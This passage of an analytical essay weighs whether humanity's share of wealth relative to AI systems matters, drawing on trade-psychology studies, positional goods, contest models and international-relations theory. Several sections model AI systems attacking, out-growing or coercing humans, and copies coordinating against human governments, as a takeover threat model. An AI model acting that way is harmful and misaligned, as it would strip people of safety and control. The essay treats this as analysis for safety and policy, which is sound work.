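Column E is best for both boys. A boy should choose it if he cares only about how much his own group gets, or if he wants the largest total. Column A gives his group 12 fewer units than column E, so he has a reason to choose it only if he wants his group to be ahead. Tajfel's participants tended to favour the columns that put their group ahead, although many compromised between a lead and a fair division.

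The result is striking because the groups had no history or conflict. But it may partly reflect the task. A boy who saw two rows of numbers labelled with two groups could easily have taken the exercise for a contest and tried to win it. He was also giving up someone else's money, which is easier than giving up his own.

Later researchers called the costly choice "Vladimir's choice", after an Eastern European folk tale. God offers the peasant Vladimir any wish, on condition that his neighbour Ivan will receive twice as much. Vladimir asks God to take out one of his eyes. According to the summary of later work in *The Impact of In-group Favoritism on Trade Preferences* (Mutz and Kim, 2017), most people probably don't choose as Vladimir did. They are more likely to if they see the groups as competing, or if they value hierarchy between groups over equality (a strong "social dominance orientation").

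### When another country gains more

Mutz and Kim looked for the same preference in attitudes to trade. They distinguished compatriotism, which is caring more about gains to fellow citizens than about gains to foreigners, from intergroup competition, which is wanting one's country to gain more than the other country. This closely matches the distinction between absolute resources and proportional share. Someone who felt compatriotism towards humanity would choose world 2, because humans have more resources there, but someone who saw humanity as competing with AI systems might refuse it.

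In a late 2013 survey, 2,350 Americans rated their support for a possible trade policy on a four-point scale. The researchers randomly varied who would gain or lose jobs. Participants gave much more weight to American jobs than to foreign ones. When one American would lose a job and 1,000 people in the partner country would gain one, only 22% favoured the policy.

To test for competition, Mutz and Kim kept the American job gain the same and varied whether the partner country gained or lost jobs. Average support was almost identical in the two versions, at 2.78 and 2.74. On average, Americans wanted more jobs for Americans and cared little whether the other country gained or lost them.

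The average combined opposite reactions. People below the median in social dominance orientation preferred the policy that helped both countries, while people above it preferred the one that hurt the partner. The half of the sample who had said in an earlier survey that trade helps one country's employment and hurts the other's also preferred the policy that hurt the partner. So δ may be well above zero for many people when the rival is another country, while others may be pleased to see that country do well.

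Participants also thought that the United States had gained more when the other country lost jobs, even though the American gain was the same. If people similarly underestimated humans' gains when AI systems also gained, some would reject world 2 because they misjudged its absolute benefits. In a survey, that reaction could look like concern about relative standing, but it could disappear once they understood the numbers.

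Mutz and Kim's policies don't cover the case where both sides gain but one gains far more. The move from world 1 to world 2 is such a case, because humans gain 9,000 units and AI systems gain 990,000, or 110 times as much. *Relative Gains in the Shadow of a Trade War* (Yeung and Quek, 2022) tested how people respond to unequal gains during the trade dispute between the United States and China. It found that when both countries gain, people want their own country to gain more. But when the other country loses, concern for the losers offsets the desire to be ahead, even if the losers are Chinese.

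In World 2 both sides gain, so Yeung and Quek's result suggests that its lopsided division would bother people. Concern for the losers might also restrain people less when they compete with AI systems than when they compete with other countries, since people in the payment game showed so little concern for machines. For example, people who wouldn't want China to lose jobs might be willing to see AI systems lose resources.

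How much people mind falling behind also depends on the rival. Yeung and Quek describe an experiment from 2002 in which Rousseau asked Americans about a trade agreement that would bring small gains to the United States and major gains to another country. People were more likely to support it when the other country was Russia or Canada than when it was China or Japan. The gains were the same in every version, so the difference in support came from which country would gain more. People might likewise accept a large share of resources going to an AI system they trusted, but resent the same share going to one they saw as a competitor.

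### Humanity as one side

These findings would apply to AIs only if people identified with humanity much as Americans identify with the United States. Mutz and Kim point out that people in large, impersonal and diverse groups are less willing to see themselves as belonging together. Humanity is larger and more diverse than any nation. A few participants in their study did appeal to humanity, and one wrote that "humanity, not nationality, is what matters". But most who commented on foreigners and compatriots were thinking about their country.

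On the other hand, humanity has never had to share the world with another group that could own property and bargain. People may rarely think of themselves as human because nearly everyone they deal with is human. Tajfel's schoolboys favoured groups that had existed for only a few minutes, so people don't need a long shared history to favour their own group. In Santoro and Monin's experiment, people started emphasising what set humans apart after reading just one article about AI.

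People would also have to see AI systems as a single group, separate from their own. They might not if different systems worked with different companies or governments. An American might regard an AI system that managed American factories as part of her own side, and resent a Chinese system more than the combined wealth of all AI systems. She would then be comparing two groups that each included humans and machines, and she could learn little about how her side was doing from humanity's total share.

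The boundary between humans and AIs would be much clearer if a single AI system openly kept resources from everyone, or if AI systems coordinated against human governments. If people then reacted as Mutz and Kim's participants did, those who already think that one group's gain has to be another's loss would be especially likely to want humanity to stay ahead.

Even then, people would have to want the lead for the sake of standing. Yeung and Quek cite an experiment by Herrmann, Tetlock and Diascro in which Americans favoured trade restrictions most when the United States was losing ground to a country that was both wealthy and an enemy. Losing ground to an enemy is dangerous as well as humiliating. Similarly, a person might want humanity to own more than the AI systems only because they fear what a richer rival could do with its wealth.

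## When does relative wealth matter to someone who feels no envy?

Someone can want to keep up with her rivals' wealth without caring about status. Suppose Ana has never envied anyone, and she wants to buy the last house for sale in her village. If another bidder has twice her money, she may lose the house. If he later takes her to court over a boundary, he can hire better lawyers. Other people's wealth affects whether Ana gets what she wants, even though she doesn't care about it for its own sake.

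These reasons are instrumental, meaning that relative wealth matters as a means to something else. They don't depend on whom people compare themselves with, since Ana loses the house whether a neighbour or an AI system outbids her. They therefore avoid the main weakness of the argument from status, which is that people may not compare themselves with AIs. But they apply only where people and AI systems want the same scarce things, or where one side can use its wealth against the other.

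### Bidding for goods in fixed supply

In Hirsch's terms, coastline belongs to the positional economy because nobody can make much more of it. Suppose a government auctions 100 plots of coast, and every bidder spends the same fraction *b* of their wealth on them. If total wealth is *R*, the bids add up to *bR* and each plot costs *bR*/100. A group with a share *s* of the wealth spends *bsR*, so it gets

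*bsR* ÷ (*bR*/100) = 100*s* plots.

Both *b* and *R* cancel out. The group's share of the land equals its share of the wealth, however rich everyone is.

The earlier comparison of world 1 and world 2 left this effect out, because its units measured what people could buy after any rise in prices. Suppose the units now measure only goods that machines can make more of, and everyone spends a tenth of their wealth on plots.

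| | Human wealth | AI wealth | Price of a plot | Plots humans get |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World 1 | 1,000 | 0 | 1 | 100 |
| World 2 | 10,000 | 990,000 | 1,000 | 1 |
| World 2 with everyone ten times richer | 100,000 | 9,900,000 | 10,000 | 1 |

Humans in world 2 have ten times as many manufactured goods but only one plot of coast. Making everyone even richer would only raise the price of that plot.

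Whether Ana should prefer world 1 depends on how much of her budget goes on things like coastline. Call that fraction φ, and apply the logarithmic model to both kinds of goods. Moving to world 2 multiplies her other goods by 10 and divides her fixed-supply goods by 100, so her utility changes by

(1 − φ) ln 10 − φ ln 100 = (1 − 3φ) ln 10.

This is the same formula as for someone who compares herself with AI systems, with φ in place of γ. Ana feels no envy, but she still prefers world 1 if φ, the share of her budget she spends on goods in fixed supply, is above a third. If world 2 contains a billion units and humans still hold 1% of them, or 10 million, she prefers world 1 only if φ is above two thirds. If humans hold only 10,000 of the billion, the threshold falls to one sixth, because they can then afford only a thousandth of a plot. With φ at a tenth, as in the table, she is clearly better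 off in world 2.

The auction assumes that people start with no land. Suppose instead that humans already own all 100 plots and their 10,000 units of other goods when the AI systems arrive, and that everyone wants to hold a tenth of their total wealth in land. The price settles at about 1,111 units a plot, which makes the humans' land worth about 111,000 units. They choose to keep about 11 plots and sell the other 89 for about 99,000 units of other goods, though anyone who prefers to keep all their plots can. Rising land prices therefore hurt people who have to buy or rent but benefit owners.

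AI systems may also want different things. If humans spend a fraction *b*ₕ of their wealth on land and AI systems spend a fraction *b*ₐ, humans get

*sb*ₕ / (*sb*ₕ + (1 − *s*)*b*ₐ)

of it. With 1% of the wealth and *b*ₕ at a tenth, humans get about half of the land if AI systems spend only a thousandth of their wealth on it, but 0.2% if AI systems spend half. What AI systems want can therefore matter more than how much they own.

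### What will stay scarce?

Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), by the economist Philip Trammell, lists goods that might stay scarce when machines can do all human work. They include natural resources, unspoilt beaches, historical artefacts, cleared flight paths for private jets, and anything one seller controls through a patent. Such goods can be a small part of spending now and a large part later, if everything else becomes cheap. Mining, for example, is only 1.2% of American output.

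People's ability to bid for these goods depends on their income, which for most people now comes from work. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, models an economy in which computers can do all valuable work and computing power grows without limit. He distinguishes bottleneck work, which must expand for the economy to keep growing, from supplementary work, which need not. Producing energy is probably a bottleneck, while hospitality and live performance are probably supplementary. Computers eventually do all the bottleneck work, though people may work alongside them. Some supplementary work may stay entirely in human hands, but no employer will pay a person more than it would cost to replace them with computing power. Output keeps growing while wages level off, so labour's share of income approaches zero.

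Restrepo cites estimates of up to 10¹⁸ calculations a second for a human brain and 10⁵⁴ for all the computers that people might eventually build. Ten billion brains could do up to 10²⁸ calculations a second, so in the limit labour's share would be at most about one part in 10²⁶.

Yet total wages never fall below their level before AGI. Restrepo argues that a group of workers could always set up a zone without AGI and produce what they produced before, so if they choose to work in the wider economy, they must earn at least as much there. But he points out that this argument fails if production needs something else that is scarce, such as land, because the zone would have to compete with the AGI economy for it. He expects the damage to be limited, since AGI would also help to expand the supply of land and energy. Even if it didn't, wages and rents together would still rise. Humanity as a whole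 would then gain, provided that humans own the land, but a tenant who lives on her wages alone might still lose.

Labour's share of income is different from humanity's share. If people own the computers, wages can be a negligible part of total income while humans still receive all of it.

Human work might keep more of its value than Restrepo expects, because it too is in limited supply. In *What will be scarce?*, Imas, an economist at Google DeepMind and the University of Chicago, describes a "relational sector" of goods and services that people value partly because a human was involved, such as teaching, nursing, therapy and craftwork. In one of his experiments, people bidding for art prints would pay 44% more for the only copy of a human-made print than for one of many copies, but only 21% more when the print was made by AI. He concludes that AI involvement makes an object seem easy to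 reproduce. The wish for something exclusive is itself a relative value, so Ana might not share it, but she could still prefer a human nurse.

Scarce human work differs from scarce land because AI systems may not want it. If they have no interest in live ballet, *b*ₐ is zero, people bid only against one another, and humans get all the seats, however small their share of total wealth. But dancers would then earn nothing from AI systems. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel raised this point in a June 2026 interview, *Economics of AGI episode w Alex Imas and Phil Trammell*. He said people would spend some of their income on machine-made goods, while much of the machine economy would be a closed loop that never paid a human barista. He suggested that the human economy would therefore become a smaller and smaller share of the whole.

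Trammell takes the case for human work seriously enough to give a model in which it wins. If *K* is the amount of machine-made goods a person has and *L* the amount of human-made ones, let her utility be

*u* = 10(1 − *e*⁻ᴷ) + (1 − *e*⁻ᴸ).

Machine-made goods can give her at most 10 units of utility, and human-made goods at most 1. In a competitive market, prices are proportional to what one more unit of each good is worth to her. With *L* fixed at 1, about 9% of her spending goes to human work when *K* is 1, 52% when *K* is 5 and 99% when *K* is 10. The share rises because, as *K* grows, another machine-made good becomes worth almost nothing to her.

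He doubts that this will happen, because people keep inventing new things to buy. An economist in Mongolia a thousand years ago might have predicted that once everyone had enough horses, cheese and yurts, they would spend all their money on singers. Instead, people invented cars and smartphones, and singers still receive a tiny fraction of spending. People also have limited time, and an evening at a human concert is one they can't spend on any better entertainment that machines can offer.

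Imas replies that richer households already spend disproportionately on things like restaurant meals and education, and that relational work employs nearly 50 million Americans. In a comment under Imas's essay, Trammell answered that what rich people buy at one moment is weak evidence of what they will buy once new goods exist. They disagree less than it appears, because Imas accepts that labour's share may fall and claims only that it will remain substantial. Trammell's argument seems stronger about the long run, since new inventions have kept the same prediction from coming true for a thousand years.

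Humanity's share depends more on whether AI systems will bid for land, energy and raw materials. They probably will, because AI systems that spend less would grow richer than others earning the same return, as people did in an earlier example. Patel and Trammell similarly argued in the Patel interview that most wealth will eventually belong to those, human or AI, who always want more capital and so keep saving. Such an AI system would have little use for a beach as a beach, but it would want the energy and materials to build more computers. Imas objected that rich people have usually ended up spending their fortunes or building libraries. Patel thought this was because they die, which AI systems need not do.

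New technology can also make a scarce input less important. Forethought notes that farmers have learned to grow food on less and less land. So a person's φ is hard to predict. It could fall if people find substitutes for land and minerals, or rise if AI makes everything cheap except energy, which AI systems also use.

### Contests

Relative wealth also matters when two sides compete for something that only one can have, such as a verdict or an election. A common model gives a side that spends *x* against a rival spending *y* a chance of winning of

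*p* = *x*/(*x* + *y*).

If two sides in a contest each spend 10, each has a 50% chance of winning, and the same is true if each spends 1,000. If one spends 10 and the other 990, the first side's chance is 1%. So when everyone spends the same fraction of their wealth on a contest, each side's chance of winning equals its share of the wealth. Forethought calls the things people buy to win contests "contest goods", and its examples include weapons, cybersecurity, legal services, marketing and religious or political persuasion. Someone who wants only to spread her religion may therefore have to match her rivals' wealth.

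However, a side need not spend a fixed fraction of its wealth on every contest. Suppose the prize is worth 100 units to each side, and each does best by spending 25 if the other does the same. Humans with 10,000 units and AI systems with 990,000 can both afford this, so humans have an even chance despite owning only 1% of the wealth.

Wealth matters once the prize is so large that the poorer side can't afford to match its rival's spending. If the prize is worth 100,000, each side would like to spend 25,000, but humans have only 10,000. If they spend all of it, the AI systems do best by spending about 21,600, and humans have a 32% chance of winning. That chance falls to 1% only if the stakes are so high that both sides spend everything. Humanity's share of wealth is therefore a poor guide to its chances in an ordinary lawsuit, but a better one in a struggle for survival.

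Contests also differ in how reliably the bigger spender wins. One can represent this by raising each side's spending to a power *m*:

*p* = *x*ᵐ/(*x*ᵐ + *y*ᵐ).

The table gives humans' chance of winning.

| Humans' share of the spending | *m* = 0.5 | *m* = 1 | *m* = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9% | 1% | Close to 0 |
| 20% | 33% | 20% | 0.1% |
| 40% | 45% | 40% | 12% |
| 60% | 55% | 60% | 88% |

Trammell suggests that court cases may be of the first kind. Once both sides have good lawyers, the evidence mostly decides the result, and further spending achieves little. In war, large forces might instead reduce the role of the luck that sometimes lets an underdog win, so the bigger spender almost certainly wins.

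When *m* is high, a proportional share is the wrong thing to aim for. Raising humans' share of military spending from 1% to 20% would cost a great deal and hardly improve their chances, while raising it from 40% to 60% would turn probable defeat into probable victory. People who expected a decisive war would want to stay above about half, and would gain little from preserving a share well below that.

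### Relative gains between countries

Political scientists have debated for decades whether countries should care about relative wealth for the sake of security. Realists hold that countries often refuse to cooperate for fear that others will gain more, because no world government protects them from one another. Their opponents, the neoliberal institutionalists, see more room for cooperation because they assume that countries care mostly about their own absolute gains. Game Theory 101's *The Relative Gains Problem* explains the realists' concern by pointing out that a trading partner can spend its gains on weapons instead of schools and parks, so a country may prefer no trade to a very unequal agreement.

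Powell (1991), in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory*, argued that a country that cares only about its own wealth will worry about relative gains in some circumstances and ignore them in others, so the disagreement did not have to be about what countries want. The country's concern depends mostly on how much using force would lose it. According to E-International Relations, cooperation is unlikely when countries would lose little by fighting, and becomes feasible when the losses would be large enough to deter them.

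In a simplified example, two countries have 100 units of wealth each, and neither cares how rich the other is. A trade agreement would give country A 10 more units and country B 30 more. Afterwards, both would spend the same fraction of their wealth on arms, and the winner of any war would take everything. Suppose war is decisive, with *m* = 5. Country A, with 110 units against 130, would have only a 30% chance of winning. Country B could expect about 167 of the combined 240 units from a war, before subtracting the cost of fighting, compared with 130 in peace.

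If war would cost B less than 37 units, B gains by attacking. A could then expect to end up with about 73 units, so it should refuse the agreement and keep its 100. If war would cost B 50 units, B stays at peace, and A, whose goals are the same in both cases, should accept because 110 is more than 100.

The number of countries matters too. In *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, Snidal (1991) found that concern for relative gains can impede cooperation between two countries but has much less effect when there are more. Suppose an agreement gives A 10 units and B 12, and each starts with 100. If they are the only two countries, A's share of total wealth falls from 50% to 49.5%. If there are eight other countries with 100 units each, A's share rises from 10% to 10.8%. A loses slightly to B but gains on everyone else, so it should sign even if it cares only about its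 share.

Joseph Grieco, a leading defender of the realist view, objected to both models in *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation* (Grieco, Powell and Snidal, 1993). He thought that Snidal's assumptions avoided the realists' arguments, and that Powell had left out other reasons why countries might be sensitive to relative gains. Snidal responded with a further proof that his result about numbers did not depend on the disputed assumptions. Even so, a country may have one neighbour that is much more dangerous than the rest. If B is the only country able to invade A, gaining on eight distant countries does little to make A safer.

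Snidal's result is reassuring about AI only if AI systems act separately. Systems with different owners and goals might compete with one another, and humans could trade with some without strengthening the rest. But copies of a single system might cooperate perfectly. *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (Bostrom and Shulman 2023) points out that if an AI's goals don't refer to itself, its copies will all pursue the same outcome. Those copies would count as one rival in Snidal's model. If humanity were also united, there would be only two sides, which is the case where relative gains matter most.

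### Outgrowing a rival in space

Current wealth may be a poor guide to future power if one side can grow much faster. Bostrom and Shulman argue that a society with access to the resources of space could quickly far outgrow societies without it, which would eventually be powerless in a conflict. They think a race to grow until one side has overwhelming military dominance may be more likely than an early attack with heavy losses. A society with that dominance may be able to coerce the others with very little loss to itself.

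Suppose a society on Earth has 1,000 units of wealth and stops growing, while an AI-run economy in space starts with 10 units and doubles every year. The space economy is richer after seven years and about 10,000 times as rich after twenty. Nobody on Earth has lost anything, so people who looked only at their own living standards would see no reason to worry until they were too weak to resist.

In this case, humanity's falling share is a useful warning because it changes long before the amount humans hold. The losses from using force, on which Powell's result depends, also change with growth. An agreement may be safe while war would cause heavy losses, but become dangerous later if it allows one side to grow until that side would lose little by fighting.

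Most resources, even within the solar system, lie beyond Earth, so Bostrom and Shulman think that today's territorial and property arrangements don't offer a stable framework for deciding who gets them. They suggest adding to the Outer Space Treaty to reduce the risk of conflict over those resources.

### How much power is enough?

A small share of the world's resources can be safer than a large one if it better matches its holder's power. In *Stability and the Distribution of Power*, Powell (1996) modelled two countries bargaining over a division of benefits. He found that the probability of war depends on how far the existing division differs from the distribution of power. When the two roughly match, neither country can expect to gain enough from fighting to make up for its losses.

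In a simple version, let *h* be the fraction of all resources that humans hold, *w* their chance of winning a war, and *c* the cost of the war to the AI systems as a fraction of all resources. If the winner takes everything, AI systems expect 1 − *w* − *c* from a war and have 1 − *h* in peace. They gain by attacking if

*h* − *w* > *c*.

| Humans' share of resources | Humans' chance of winning | Cost to AI systems | Does an attack pay? |
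|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 40% | 10% | Yes |
| 50% | 45% | 10% | No |
| 1% | 1% | 0.1% | No |
| 1% | 0% | 0.1% | Yes |
| 1% | 0% | 5% | No |

In the first row, humans own as much as in Christiano's 99% case, but they are in danger because they own far more than they can defend. They might prevent a war by handing over some of their wealth, since both sides would rather avoid the damage. Preserving humanity's share of wealth would do little to protect humans if the AI systems managed the weapons.

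Humans in the last row have no chance of winning, but they are safe because conquering them would cost more than they own. When *w* is zero, the condition for an attack becomes *h* > *c*, which in absolute terms means that humans own more than the war would cost. In world 2, humans could deter an attack if they were able to make it cost the AI systems more than 10,000 units. The AI systems' own 990,000 units don't directly affect this threshold, but the AI systems could spend them on defences that made such damage much harder to inflict.

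Security is therefore mainly a reason to stay above some threshold of power. Once attacking humans is no longer worthwhile, more power adds little to their safety, and below the threshold a small increase may not help at all. The threshold depends on weapons, defences and what humans own, so it needn't correspond to any particular share of resources. Bidding for coastline or energy is different, because doubling humanity's share of total wealth doubles what humans can buy, whether the share rises from 1% to 2% or from 2% to 4%. This is a reason to care about humanity's proportional share, and there is no level at which a larger share stops helping, but it applies only to the part of people's spending that goes on things AI systems also want.

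Laws and treaties could reduce the need for power. If courts reliably protected Ana's property, she would not need to defend it herself, although she might still object morally to depending on a stronger party's goodwill. Secure property rights would not help her buy land she didn't already own, however, since an AI system could legally outbid her. With secure enough institutions, a very small share might satisfy most people. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that, given how rich digital minds could make the world, 0.01% of all resources may be more than 90% as desirable as the whole from an ordinary human point of view.

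Those institutions would have to be far more reliable than present ones. Bostrom and Shulman warn that if wars and expropriations continue at their historical rate, but on the timescale of digital minds, a human would live through an implausible number of them in an ordinary lifetime. If a country has one such upheaval a century and a digital society runs a hundred times as fast, people would have to survive one every year.

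One possible solution is a "treaty bot", an AI system built to enforce an agreement permanently. Two rivals could build one together so that both understood how it worked, but this fails if one side can hide a flaw that the other can't find. Alternatively, the less capable side could design it and the more capable side could inspect it, which fails if the less capable side can't build one that is good enough. Humans dealing with much more intelligent AI systems would be the less capable side. A treaty is therefore most likely to protect them if they design how it will be enforced while they can still do so themselves, and before a richer rival has grown strong enough to ignore it.

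## If standing relative to AIs matters, is proportional share the right measure of it?

When people bid against AI systems for land, what they can buy depends on humanity's share of wealth. In a decisive war, it matters mainly which side has more. Someone who values humanity's standing relative to AI systems for its own sake, and not as a means to land or safety, also has to say what good standing is. She might want humanity to own most of the wealth, humanity to be no poorer than the richest AI, or the average person to have as much as the average AI. A policy that achieves one of these goals can prevent another from being met.

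### Five measures and one rival

Suppose humanity and a single AI system together own everything. If humanity's share is *s*, the AI's is 1 − *s*. The gap between their holdings, as a fraction of the total, is *s* − (1 − *s*) = 2*s* − 1, and the ratio of humanity's holdings to the AI's is *s*/(1 − *s*). Humanity ranks first if *s* is above one half and second if it is below.

| Humanity's share | Gap | Ratio | Rank |
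|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | −98% | 0.01 | 2nd |
| 10% | −80% | 0.11 | 2nd |
| 40% | −20% | 0.67 | 2nd |
| 60% | +20% | 1.5 | 1st |
| 90% | +80% | 9 | 1st |
| 99% | +98% | 99 | 1st |

The fifth measure, holdings per head, divides each side's resources by the number of its members. If there are *H* people and *N* copies of the AI, the average person has *s*/(1 − *s*) × *N*/*H* times as much as the average copy. If neither population changes size, this is the ratio *s*/(1 − *s*) multiplied by a constant.

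The gap between humanity's share and the AIs' share rises by two percentage points for every point humanity gains. The ratio of humanity's share to the AIs' rises faster as humanity's share, *s*, grows, with a slope of 1/(1 − *s*)². Going from 1% to 2% adds about 0.01 to the ratio, while going from 98% to 99% adds 50. Humanity's rank changes only when its share reaches one half.

When outcomes are certain, these differences hardly affect which one to choose, because a larger share is never worse on any of the measures. They matter when there is risk. On Christiano's goal, a guaranteed 99% is as good as a 99% chance of everything. That is right for someone who values either share itself or the gap, since the gap is twice the share minus one, and so the gamble with the higher average share also has the higher average gap. Someone who values rank would take the guarantee, and would be just as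 happy with a guaranteed 51%. Someone who values the ratio would swap the guaranteed 99% for a 1% chance of 99.999% and a 99% chance of nothing, because a 1% chance of a ratio of about 100,000 averages about 1,000, compared with 99 for the guarantee.

The value of the future is proportional to humanity's share only for someone who values share itself. For someone who values the gap between humanity's share and the AIs' share, it rises linearly with humanity's share but is zero when humanity has half. For people who value the ratio or rank, an extra percentage point can be worth almost nothing or a great deal, depending on the share humanity already has.

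Someone who cares about humanity's share need not value it linearly. The earlier model of comparisons on humanity's behalf used ln *s*, which makes every doubling of share equally valuable. Going from 1% to 2% is worth as much as going from 50% to 100%, and ending up with nothing is infinitely bad, so someone with these values would refuse any gamble that might leave humanity with nothing. Studies of neighbours' incomes and colleagues' pay can't tell us which curve is right for humanity, because few of the people in them had as little as a hundredth of what the others had.

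When everyone's holdings grow at the same rate, the gap in units also widens, while the gap as a fraction of the total stays the same. In a growing economy, a policy that kept humanity's share fixed at a third would satisfy someone who cared about share but would seem worse every year to someone who cared about the gap in units. The post *Gradual Paths to Collective Flourishing* suggests that such inequality may be acceptable if everyone's resources grow by many orders of magnitude.

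### Several rivals

How AI systems divide their resources among themselves makes no difference to humanity's share, but it can decide humanity's rank.

| | Humanity's share | Humanity's rank | Lead over the richest AI | Ratio to the average AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One AI holds 60% | 40% | 2nd | −20 points | 0.67 |
| Sixty AIs hold 1% each | 40% | 1st | +39 points | 40 |

Share and rank can move in opposite directions. Suppose humanity holds 30% of resources and seven AIs hold 10% each. If humanity's share then rises to 45% while the seven AIs merge into one that holds 55%, humanity has a larger share but drops from first place to second. Someone who cares about rank might therefore do better to campaign for a law against AI mergers than for a larger human share.

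Rank also depends on who counts as a single holder. Counting sixty AIs separately but eight billion people as one is odd. If the people in the second row of the table are also counted separately, and divide their 40% equally, each AI has 200 million times as much as each person, and every person ranks below every AI. The uneven count might make sense if people pooled their resources through a world government while the AIs competed with one another. But if all sixty AIs had the same goal and acted together, they would be one rival with 60%, and humanity would be second again.

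Measuring standing by share avoids these questions, because it only requires deciding which resources belong to humans and which to AI systems. This is an advantage when nobody knows how many AI systems there will be or how closely they will cooperate.

### Holdings per head when AIs can be copied

Counting individuals is harder still. *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI*, a post about economists' models of delegated work, points out that copying and running an AI is easy, while expanding the human workforce by teaching is hard. The number of AIs could therefore change enormously while their total wealth stayed the same. Suppose 100 people hold 400 units, or 4 each, and AI systems hold 600. With 100 AIs, each would hold an average of 6 units, but with 1,000 AIs, the average would be 0.6.

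| Number of AI copies | Units per copy | Units per person | Average person ÷ average copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 12 | 4 | 0.33 |
| 150 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| 15,000 | 0.04 | 4 | 100 |

No wealth changes hands between the first row and the last, and humanity's share stays at 40%. Yet the average person goes from having a third of an AI's wealth to having a hundred times as much. The 15,000 copies look poor, but if they all work towards the same goal, they can together bid 600 units for a piece of land, just as the 50 could. An AI system that wanted to reassure people who compared their wealth with the average AI's could make more copies of itself.

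It is also unclear what counts as one AI. It could be a model, each running copy of a model, or each task a copy performs, and some copies may run for only a few minutes. The choice could change the number of AIs by a factor of millions.

Holdings per person has a worse fault as a target, because it rises when people die and falls when they have more children. If half of the 100 people die and the survivors inherit their property, holdings per person rise from 4 units to 8. Share has the opposite weakness of ignoring population. Humanity's 400 units are 40% of the total whether 100 people live on them comfortably or a million barely survive.

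### A rivalry that can absorb any amount

On any of these measures, people may devote a larger share of their spending to standing as they get richer. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse discuss this possibility in Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), beginning with an argument for optimism. People soon have enough food and comfort, so if they became millions of times richer, they might spend nearly everything on helping others, even if they cared about others only a little.

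MacAskill and Moorhouse agree that most resources would probably go toward the wants that fade most slowly as people satisfy them, but they doubt that these wants would be altruistic. Someone might want to collect galaxies for their own sake, build more and more shrines to her own image, or have more galactic-scale art installations than her rival.

A small model shows how this last wish can use up almost any budget. Two equally rich rivals each divide their money between comfort, *c*, and art, *x*. If the other spends *y* on art, each has a utility of

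*u* = −1/*c* + *x*/(*x* + *y*).

The first part can never rise above zero, so comfort can add only a limited amount. The second part is the person's share of all the art. Each person does best when one more unit of comfort adds as much value as one more unit of art, which means that 1/*c*² = *y*/(*x* + *y*)². Since the rivals are alike, *x* equals *y*, and the condition becomes *x* = *c*²/4.

| Budget of each rival | Spent on comfort | Spent on art | Fraction spent on art | Share of all art |
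|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 33% | 50% |
| 120 | 20 | 100 | 83% | 50% |
| 10,200 | 200 | 10,000 | 98% | 50% |

In the last row, the rivals spend 10,000 times as much on art as in the first, but each still owns half of it. Neither has gained standing, and either would lose standing by stopping while the other kept building.

In his essay for Forethought on the future of labour, Trammell explains why goods valued for relative standing keep their value as they become more abundant. If someone cares about her share of a good, a 1% increase in her holdings is worth about the same to her no matter how much of the good exists. If she cares only about having the most, and is tied with her rivals, one more unit can be worth as much to her when she has a million units as when she has ten.

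Rivals can also compete for status by owning productive assets. Trammell notes that people already buy sports teams, racehorses and newspapers for this reason. In the purest form of this competition, they try to become the world's wealthiest person. He thinks that once machines can build more machines without human labour, just two people competing in this way could in principle drive capital's share of all income to 100%.

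It is hard to say how common such rivalry would be. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that the world's billionaires own about $16 trillion, which would earn $800 billion a year at a 5% return, but give away only about $50 billion a year. This is weak evidence that great wealth doesn't make people spend mostly on others, but it doesn't show that they spend the rest on outdoing one another. Keynes was more hopeful in *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren*. He thought that once everyone had enough, piling up wealth would lose its social importance and people would regard the love of money as "a somewhat disgusting morbidity". Even then, people who wanted to outdo others might compete in art instead of money.

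The example of the art collector gives little support to using humanity's share of resources as a measure of standing, because she wants more art than others have, not more resources in general. Suppose humans hold 1% of all resources and spend half of them on art, while AI systems hold the rest and spend a thousandth of it on art. Humans then have about five times as much art as the AI systems, so humanity is far ahead by her standard despite its small share of resources.

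### Two counterexamples to share as a target

A measure can accurately describe what someone cares about and still be a bad target for policy. Suppose humans hold 1 of 100 units of resources and want to raise their share to 10%. They could do this in at least three ways.

| | Humans hold | AI systems hold | Total | Humanity's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 1 | 99 | 100 | 1% |
| AI systems hand over 9 units | 10 | 90 | 100 | 10% |
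| Human holdings grow | 11 | 99 | 110 | 10% |
| A war destroys 90 of the AI systems' units | 1 | 9 | 10 | 10% |

Someone who looks only at share has to treat the last three rows as equally good, even though humans end up ten times as rich in the first, eleven times as rich in the second and no richer in the third. A government that tried only to raise the share would choose whichever method was easiest, and destroying things is often easier than making them. It could accept a war that also destroyed half of what humans had, since half a unit out of 5 is still 10%.

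Most of the other measures have the same fault. The war narrows the gap from 98 units to 8 and raises the ratio from 1/99 to 1/9. It doesn't change humanity's rank, because the AI systems together still own more. But destroying a little over 98 of their 99 units would put humanity first.

In some cases people would gain from the destruction. If AI systems had been bidding against them for coastline, people could now afford more of it. But then people would hold more land than before, so an accurate count of their resources would have gone up, whereas in the example it stays at 1.

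The second counterexample involves growth. Suppose human resources double while AI resources triple. Humanity's new share is

2*s*/(2*s* + 3(1 − *s*)) = 2*s*/(3 − *s*),

which is lower than *s* unless humanity began with nothing or everything. A share of 50% falls to 40%, and a share of 10% falls to 6.9%. Someone who judges by share has to call this a loss, even if every person is now twice as rich. She would have to prefer a world in which nothing had grown.

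The ratio of human to AI resources also falls, by a third, but the gap between them can grow. If humans start with 90 units and AI systems with 10, and human resources double while AI resources triple, humans end up with 180 units and AI systems with 30. Humanity's share falls from 90% to 86%, but its lead grows from 80 units to 150. At these growth rates, the lead increases whenever humanity starts with more than two thirds of the total.

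*What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI* reports Christiano's comments on a case much like this one. He said that AI would probably increase people's absolute wealth, and compared this to the way a rising China makes Americans better off unless there is a conflict. He still saw a problem, because people care about their fraction of influence over the future as well as their wealth in the short term. A note in the paper says it is unclear why the fraction should matter rather than the total, and tentatively suggests that the reason is that influence is zero-sum and resources are finite.

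That guess is more convincing for influence than for wealth. Suppose a parliament decides how to use the solar system, and humans and AI systems have 100 votes each. If human votes double and AI votes triple, humans have 200 of the 500 votes and less say than before. But a person with twice as much food has more to eat, however much others have. The growth counterexample is therefore a much stronger objection to aiming for a share of resources than to aiming for a share of influence.

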